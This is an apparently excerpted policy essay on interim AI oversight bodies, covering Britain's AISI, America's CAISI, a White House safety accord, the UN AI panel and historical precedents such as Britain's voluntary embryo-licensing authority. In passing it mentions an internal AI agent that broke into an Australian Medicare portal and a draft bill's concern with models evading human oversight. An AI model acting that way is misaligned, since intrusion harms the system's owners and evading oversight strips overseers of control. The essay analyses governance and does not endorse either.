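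If Smith is right, Britain could gain the power to compel testing without passing an AI bill. The British rule on recombinant DNA is a precedent, because ministers made it under a general workplace safety act. Even on the narrower reading, the government would gain some binding authority over information. The timing suggests that the summer's incidents did more to prompt the amendment than AISI's three years of evidence.

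### Waiting for other countries

On 30 November Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of incidents. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

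Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the BBC a blunter reason on 6 December, saying that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*, 2026). He also rejected compulsory independent testing because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

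Companies would not necessarily leave. Suppose a developer earns £300 million a year in Britain, and a compulsory test would cost it £5 million and delay a new model by four weeks. Even if it earned nothing during those weeks, it would lose about £28 million, far less than it would lose by giving up the British market. The EU already has binding rules for the most advanced models and can restrict access to models that break them. But the EU has more than six times Britain's population, and a developer might worry that other countries would copy a British test.

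Reynolds's argument is stronger if the obstacle is the US government. In September 2026, AISI went 17 days without access to new models after a White House request to companies. A British statute could punish a company for complying with such a request, but it couldn't make American officials withdraw the request. But Britain had passed no law when it lost access, so avoiding legislation doesn't protect its access either.

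The government's reasons for not giving AISI powers, or for not regulating more generally, have changed. In the table below, the reasons given up to April 2026 come from ministers' replies on Parallel Parliament. The later ones come from Figueiredo (2026), *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, and from the statements by Burnham and Reynolds.

| Date | Proposal | Government's answer |
|---|---|---|
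| July 2025 | Statutory powers for AISI | Existing regulators should regulate most AI at the point of use |
| October 2025 | Binding regulatory functions for AISI | Same answer; data protection, competition and equality laws already apply |
| April 2026 | Compulsory independent assessment before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities | Same answer; AISI's role is to build evidence for government |
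| September 2026 | Ban on developing superintelligent AI | Wrong approach, but narrower measures are possible |
| November 2026 | AI bill | International principles should come first |
| December 2026 | Compulsory independent testing | Britain could lose access to new models |

Only the April answer relies on AISI, although Narayan also said in August that the government would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public. Ministers could have given the other answers if AISI had never existed. The institute was also eight months old when the government promised binding rules in July 2024, so it cannot easily explain why ministers later lost interest. Displacement probably accounts for a small part of the British delay. It may still have had effects that left no record, since a government with no testers would have faced harder questions after the incidents of 2026.

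### Writing CAISI into law

The United States has come closer to giving its institute a basis in law, though the institute's name has kept changing. The Biden administration's AI Safety Institute became CAISI in 2025. On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously to advance a measure that would put it into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The September order on "super intelligence" then led to another name on the institute's official page.

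A statute would make it harder for a president to close the center or change its purpose. It would not by itself require developers to submit models, which helps explain why no committee member voted against it.

The members also postponed decisions about the center's funding and staffing. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for six years. Congress had provided up to $10 million for 2026. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called his own figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center would need. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many technical experts it could hire. Congress would still have to approve the money separately, because an authorisation doesn't provide it.

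Three weeks before the vote, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would give CAISI a statutory basis, place new duties on developers and, for three years, pre-empt state laws on how companies develop AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use the models.

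The draft's duties resemble those in California's SB 53. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, which the draft defines as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. They would also have to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft and manage the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight.

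The penalties would be tougher than California's because the $1 million maximum would apply to each day of a violation rather than to the whole violation. A month-long violation could therefore cost $30 million.

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, moving their standards on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national law. State attorneys general could still enforce these standards. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that the draft would turn a floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". His objection is mainly about future dangers. If a state discovered one in 2028 that arose during development, it could do little about it, even if Congress had done nothing.

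The three-year limit reduces that drawback but does not remove it, because three years is a long time in AI. Developers would also get used to a single set of rules and have good reason to ask Congress for an extension when the three years ended. Congress first gave the Federal Radio Commission licensing power for only one year, then repeatedly extended it.

Congress has so far passed neither a statutory basis for CAISI nor federal pre-emption, and combining the two could help or hurt the center. Some members might accept pre-emption in return for a stronger national body. But the committee unanimously supported putting the center in statute, whereas campaigners attacked pre-emption as soon as the draft came out. If party leaders insist on passing everything together, the uncontroversial CAISI measure will have to wait until the much harder argument over pre-emption is settled.

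### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies met President Trump at the White House and agreed to a set of safety commitments. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. The list of companies now includes SpaceX, which owns xAI, in place of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list.

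The accord had no deadlines at first. The companies agreed on some at a later meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House published the deadlines on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Commitment | What each company should do by 31 December 2026 | What each company should do by 31 January 2027 |
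|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on what models can do and how they behave | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| Staff with enough authority to oversee models | Form an internal safety team | No further step |
| Independent audit | Hire an external auditor | No further step |
| Review by an independent committee of the board | No step yet | Aim to hold a meeting |

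The accord sets no date for auditors to finish their work, so the companies could meet every December deadline before an outsider has examined any model. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the accord lets companies write the minimum standards for their own controls. By contrast, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, unless federal law pre-empts it.

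The agreement carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also said he might create a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the commitments "a start".

The commitments could still be useful. If auditors eventually publish their findings, legislators will know more about how these companies work. A company that breaks its public promise may also face lawsuits or lose investors' trust. But the agreement is weaker than Britain's voluntary drug scheme, in which companies promised to keep a product off the market until a committee had cleared it.

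### Did the accord displace a law?

On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. The Senate then left Washington until after the November elections.

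There is little evidence that the accord killed the bill. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had been negotiating a separate AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but the talks had stalled before the companies signed the accord. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that morning, hours before the signing, that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz told the reporters he was "frustrated" by the lack of agreement. The accord could have caused the talks to stall only if senators had known it was coming and stopped negotiating, and neither Cruz nor Klobuchar gave that as a reason.

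Warner's defeat also provides little evidence about how much support his bill had. Senators normally use unanimous consent for bills that nobody opposes, so one objection would have blocked it even if the other 99 senators had supported it.

The administration had other reasons to avoid a law. Trump already opposed federal AI legislation, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. The technology industry also had influence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

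Earlier voluntary measures are harder to rule out as a cause. CAISI signed new testing agreements in May, and in June Trump ordered voluntary government reviews of new models. Either could have made a law seem less urgent while the senators were negotiating. The accord may matter more in future than it did in September, because opponents of the next bill can say that companies are already hiring auditors. Trump has made roughly this argument, calling the accord "a form of protection" and comparing it to a constitution.

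Polls could test whether the accord reduces demand for a law. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. If the accord reduces demand for a law, these figures should fall once people have heard about it. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that the effect would be larger if people believed the whole industry had joined.

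House Speaker Mike Johnson gave a different reason for the lack of a law. He said that consensus was elusive and that fast progress in AI had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in a report by a House task force on AI. Congress had not used the report, which was published in December 2024 and was less than two years old. Kingdon thought that specialists could keep a proposal ready until an opportunity came. In AI, somebody has to keep updating the proposal, and a task force that closes after its final report can't do that.

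### Calls for another commission, and for a law

Some people responded to the deadlock by proposing another interim institution. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) calls for Congress to create a bipartisan commission, drawn from government and the private sector, to quickly work out what government should do. She also wants some measures to start at once, such as requiring independent reviewers inside AI companies.

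Baird's precedents are a commission on intelligence after the Cold War and the 9/11 Commission. The 9/11 Commission is encouraging because Congress reorganised the intelligence agencies within five months of its final report in July 2004. But that law mostly changed how government worked, and the attacks had created enormous pressure to act. The Privacy Protection Study Commission of the 1970s may be a closer comparison for AI. It asked Congress to put new duties on companies, and Congress still hasn't passed a general privacy law.

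Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for legislation two months after signing the accord. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He opposed a general pause, but wanted developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

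David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is plausible in principle, because established companies can gain from rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford. A $10 million assessment would cost a company with $100 million in annual revenue 10% of that revenue, but a company with $10 billion just 0.1%. Legislators could avoid most of this problem by exempting smaller companies, as California did and as Obernolte and Trahan's draft would.

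Parts of Amodei's plan would also restrict Anthropic more than most of its competitors. A waiting period mainly affects companies that already have the strongest models, and a government that could block training could block Anthropic's. That doesn't prove his motives are disinterested, but the proposal should be judged on whether its rules would reduce the risk. The proposal shows that a company can join a voluntary scheme and still ask for a law, which would be unexpected under the simplest version of displacement.

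### The UN panel

The United Nations' panel on AI has less power than AISI or CAISI because it does not test models. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through Resolution 79/325. Its 40 members serve three-year terms and do not represent their governments. Each year they must summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other groups where the panel presents its report.

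The mandate covers only non-military uses of AI, so the panel cannot assess autonomous weapons. The panel also has no right to see a company's models or internal records. Its members must rely on what companies, governments and outside researchers publish, so they may learn about a dangerous capability well after the developer does. They also cannot recommend a treaty, although a government could use their findings to argue for one.

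These limits helped make the panel acceptable to many governments, but not to the United States, the most important one for AI. When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. An assessment can still be useful without American support, but most of the companies that a treaty would need to cover are American, and the General Assembly cannot make the United States join it.

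On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Singapore had already proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

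A year would be very fast for a treaty. The Council of Europe took about five years to go from its advisory committee to an AI treaty, with far fewer countries and fairly weak duties. Climate policy moved faster at first. Governments created the IPCC in 1988, received its first assessment in 1990 and agreed on a framework convention in 1992. But that convention set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol set limits for rich countries in 1997, but it took effect only in 2005, and the United States never ratified it.

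A framework agreed by November 2027 would probably follow the same pattern, with general principles first and enforceable duties much later, if at all. This could delay British law, because Burnham wants international principles before a national bill. If he means a statement like the Manchester Compact, Britain could legislate soon after its G20 presidency. But if ministers wait for binding rules that cover American and Chinese developers, as Reynolds's argument seems to require, they could wait many years, and AISI would have to keep testing models by consent until then.

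## Rules that force a temporary body to hand over

AISI could go on testing with companies' consent for years because nobody has set a date for that arrangement to end. The founders of an interim body can set an end date, make voluntary duties compulsory from a certain day, or give the body rights that companies can't withdraw. But most of these rules need a statute, and people usually want them because a government is reluctant to legislate.

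### A licensing authority that called itself interim

In 1991 one British body handed over to a regulator although no such rule forced it to. The body had licensed research on human embryos and in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. In July 1984 a government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock had recommended a statutory licensing authority and a ban on research on embryos more than 14 days old.

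Many MPs wanted to ban human embryo research. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) quotes a memo from late 1984 in which the Medical Research Council, a public funder of science, considered "voluntary interim licensing arrangements" with the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill by the MP Enoch Powell to outlaw embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. The council and the college founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority the month after the vote, both to hold off a ban and to fill the gap until Parliament acted.

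Clinics and laboratories applied for a licence, and members of the authority normally visited them before deciding, according to AIM25's *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*. The authority's annual reports listed the centres it had approved. The government came to rely on these reports. A minister referred a peer to them because the health department had no central information of its own (Hansard, 1990).

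Clinics could legally operate without a licence from the authority. Its guidelines limited doctors to transferring three embryos per patient, or four in exceptional cases, because multiple births are dangerous for mothers and babies. In 1987 a private clinic at the Humana Hospital Wellington in London refused to accept the limit, and the authority withdrew its approval. The withdrawal brought the clinic bad publicity, but the authority could not stop it from treating patients.

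The authority wanted a statutory body to replace it. About 70% of respondents to a government consultation that ended in June 1987, including the authority, favoured an independent statutory regulator, and 3% preferred voluntary control (Hansard, 1988). The authority then renamed itself the Interim Licensing Authority, probably in 1989. The Lord Chancellor told peers in December 1989 that it had done so "recently" (Hansard, 1989), but Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here?* dates the change to December 1988.

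The new name made it awkward for ministers to treat voluntary licensing as a lasting solution. But the government had already announced in 1986 that it would legislate and had published its plans in 1987, so the name change probably didn't bring the law much closer.

The years of voluntary licensing may have mattered more for the law's content. Five days before the Commons voted in 1990, a team at London's Hammersmith Hospital announced the first pregnancy from embryo testing done to avoid a genetic disease. The team's leader, Robert Winston, thought the news had "decisively altered" opinion in Parliament. Theodosiou and Johnson add that Powell's bill had pushed scientists to work on such tests. A law passed in 1985 might well have banned embryo research, whereas the 1990 Act allowed it under licence. Opponents of the research could fairly say that the voluntary scheme had displaced the law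 they wanted.

The old voluntary authority kept working until its successor, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), was ready. The HFEA was due to assume its full powers on 1 August 1991 (Hansard, 1991). The Lord Chancellor had insisted that it would be "in no sense" a direct descendant of the voluntary body, though he expected it to draw on that body's experience. The HFEA took over the licensing of IVF clinics and research projects, and also regulated treatment with donated sperm. The 14-day limit became law, and practising without a licence became a crime. By mid-1992, 157 centres had applied and the HFEA had refused licences at four of them, according to The Independent's *Sub-standard fertility clinics refused licences* (1992).

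### A commission that needs forty-four ratifications

The Preparatory Commission for the nuclear test-ban treaty is also officially temporary. The countries that signed the treaty created the commission in November 1996 to build a monitoring network and prepare for a permanent organisation. It will close once the treaty is in force and the treaty's members have held their first conference.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 listed countries with nuclear technology have all ratified it. Even if each had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 doing so would be only about 10% (0.95⁴⁴). The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and nine of the 44 ratifications were missing after Russia withdrew its own in 2023. The negotiators had foreseen delay, and the treaty lets the countries that have ratified it meet to discuss how to speed up ratification,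 but those countries can't waive the requirement.

The commission has still built most of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, and its sensors detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. But it can't send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force.

Both bodies described themselves as temporary, so that description can't explain why only one handed over. Britain needed a majority in Parliament and had a government that had promised a bill. The treaty needs the consent of countries that would be giving up a weapons option, and any one of them can keep the commission provisional by refusing.

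### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a body or a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. For an interim institution, it should force legislators to decide whether they want a permanent regulator.

The largest body of evidence comes from American states. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and within about five years 36 states had one. The laws typically put agencies on a schedule for review and closed those that legislators didn't renew. By 1990 about a third of these states had repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of time and rarely closed an important agency.

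Texas has kept its sunset law since 1977. Its legislature has abolished roughly 40 agencies and merged or transferred about 50 others, a combined rate of fewer than two a year. The reviews also led to many smaller reforms, so a renewal doesn't prove that a review was useless. But this record suggests that legislators usually keep a body that is already operating, much as Congress repeatedly renewed the Federal Radio Commission's one-year licensing power.

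An end date also gives leverage to people pursuing unrelated goals. In 2017 the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, was due to close unless legislators renewed it. The lieutenant governor used the deadline to help force a special session, in which he hoped to pass a bill on transgender people's use of public toilets. Legislators renewed the board, but the bill failed.

The more serious problem arises if nobody renews the body. When a voluntary testing body expires, developers stop having their models tested, so a company that dislikes testing has every reason to let the date pass. In American IVF research, a lapse had the opposite effect. A federal ethics board lapsed around 1980, but the rules required its approval for federal funding until 1993, so the research got no federal funding in those years.

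A sunset clause may make more sense for the regulator's rules than for the interim body. The HFEA said in *Adequacy of the law on the regulation of fertility treatment* (2026) that much of the 1990 Act still worked well but parts were increasingly out of date. A fixed review would at least have put those parts back before Parliament.

### A date when voluntary duties become compulsory

Legislators can also set a date when the voluntary duties become legal ones. If they do nothing further, the rules get stricter instead of disappearing.

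Suppose a bill on AI has a one-in-ten chance of passing in any year. If testing stays voluntary until such a bill passes, the average wait is ten years. Now suppose an earlier law makes testing compulsory after two years unless a new bill stops it, and that bill also has a one-in-ten chance of passing each year. Testing then has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of becoming compulsory on time. Legislators may also find it easier to vote for a duty that is two years away.

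The EU's postponement of its high-risk AI duties suggests that 81% may be too optimistic. The EU postponed them partly because technical standards were late, so an industry that wants more time has an interest in slow standards. A legislature could reduce this problem by starting the duties that don't depend on standards, such as reporting incidents, on the original date.

### Guaranteed access

The Voluntary Licensing Authority could visit a clinic only if the clinic let it in. AISI is in the same position with AI models, as its loss of access in September 2026 showed. A statutory right to demand a model, with a penalty for refusal, would fix this. The right would need to cover models that companies use only internally, since the agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was an internal model.

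Access can still achieve little if the testers lack the staff or computers to use it, or if nobody has to act on their findings, as with Mythos and Fable.

### Duties to publish advice and answer it

After 1957 the American reactor safety committee had to publish its reports, so the Atomic Energy Commission could no longer overrule it in secret. A stronger rule also requires the government to reply. In 1974 Congress created a commission on research with human subjects and required the health secretary to publish its recommendations, then accept them within 180 days or publish reasons for refusing. The commission's work became the basis of federal rules on such research.

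No comparable deadline applied to the ethics board's 1979 report on IVF research. The report drew more than 13,000 letters, most of them hostile, and no secretary ever endorsed its recommendations. The missing deadline was probably not the main reason, since embryo research was far more controversial than most of the 1974 commission's topics. But a secretary with a deadline would have had to reject the recommendations openly.

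Ministers can comply with a duty to answer by saying no. They can also answer late, as the Australian government did when it took 17 months to reply to the Senate committee on AI. The duty works best when someone outside the government, such as Senator Anderson in the reactor dispute, is ready to use a weak answer against it.

### Independent funding

A body that depends on the firms it examines, even a statutory regulator, may hesitate to upset them. In a parliamentary motion, Alton (1994) objected that half of the HFEA's funding had to come from licensing, which he called an "intolerable system of financial inducements". Alton opposed embryo research, so he had other reasons to dislike the HFEA, but a regulator that earns money from licences has some reason to grant them.

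Public money removes that incentive but exposes the body to politics. Congress, for example, gave the Federal Radio Commission no appropriation in its first year. A levy set by statute may be the best compromise, because companies must pay it whatever their test results and can't threaten to stop. It fails if the legislature sets it too low, or if companies gain control over how the body spends it.

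### Limits on grandfathering

Legislators often exempt products already on the market, partly because a new regulator can't examine everything at once. They can limit the damage from these exemptions by giving each existing product a temporary licence that expires unless the product passes a review, so that a slow review hurts the company as well as the public.

A fixed end date for temporary licences works only if the regulator can review everything in time. Britain took 19 years to review about 39,000 older medicines, and ending all their licences on a fixed date would have harmed patients who relied on them. The HFEA had only 157 applicants. Advanced AI is closer to the HFEA's case, since AISI had tested just over 30 models by the end of 2025. But if a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, people who have downloaded them can keep using the model after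 its licence ends.

### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body that would start out voluntary and later become compulsory. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation, funded by American brokerage firms, that regulates them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency.

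Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* reports that the proposal covers American and foreign models, open and closed, and that the body would test whether users could bypass their safeguards. According to SiliconANGLE, companies would supply most of the computing and technical staff, while independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board. Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted the body running by the end of the year.

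The idea soon reached the White House. Lawfare describes a proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop, for a similar regulator that would report to the SEC. It would replace improvised controls, such as the export restrictions that had forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, which would skip the voluntary stage.

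In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think such a body could be reasonable, but that whether people trust it will depend on its design. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST. The table lists their five objections and the changes they suggest.

| Objection | Why it matters | Suggested change |
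|---|---|---|
| Independence | Companies would pay their own examiners, as banks paid the agencies that rated their products before the 2008 financial crisis | Use only non-industry money to define what "safe" and "tested" mean; let companies pay for shared testing tools |
| National security | The body would hold secrets from every leading developer and attract spies | Agree before the first test who may see which results |
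| Legitimacy | Allies may reject an American industry body, and the public also cares about jobs and privacy | Reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups |
| Access and talent | Companies decide what testers see, release by release, and employ most of the experts | Tie multiyear funding to model access, including internal models; make evaluation a stable career |
| Measurement | Tests go out of date, and a model can change after it passes | Certify companies' processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single result |

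Funding standards separately from tools is a sensible answer to the problem Alton raised, because companies could pay for computers without influencing the pass mark. But a company that supplies most of the computing can still slow the work down, and the plan needs a donor or legislature willing to fund the standards indefinitely.

Tying funding to access would make it harder for companies to withdraw quietly. But a company under contract could still withdraw both and accept the consequences. Only a law could force it to submit a model. Hassabis's plan would do the most to limit grandfathering if the compulsory stage also covered models already in use, but he framed the duty around new releases.

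### Who would end the voluntary stage?

Under the plan Nguyen and colleagues describe, participation would become a condition of deployment in the United States "once the process has proven itself", but their design doesn't settle who decides when that has happened.

If the body's own board decides when to hand over, companies will have a strong interest in who sits on it. They might say that the tests are too immature to be compulsory. But the largest companies might want them made compulsory early, because that would burden smaller rivals and developers of open models. FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry representatives, but Nguyen and colleagues note concerns that even such a board can drift from public priorities.

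The White House could decide faster, and the controls on Fable 5 show that it can already keep a model off the market. But it lifted those controls after informal negotiations, and a later president could drop the condition just as easily. A court might also find that existing law doesn't support a general testing requirement, as one did with Hoover's radio licences in 1926.

That leaves Congress, which has been slow to make this kind of decision before. FINRA's main predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, began work in 1939 under a law that left membership voluntary. Congress waited until 1983 to require almost all brokerage firms that dealt with the public to join such an association. Brokers still had to obey securities law during those 44 years, and from 1964 the SEC directly supervised those that stayed out, which made the delay less risky. AI developers that stayed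 out of Hassabis's body would face no equivalent federal supervision.

An open-ended condition is especially weak when there is no settled science of testing, because someone can always argue that the process hasn't yet proven itself. Congress could avoid this by setting a fixed date from which every leading developer must submit its models and let the body publish its findings. The body could receive the power to refuse a release later, after it had shown how often its tests gave wrong answers. Companies could still lobby to postpone the first date, but they couldn't use the weakness of the tests to justify withholding their models.
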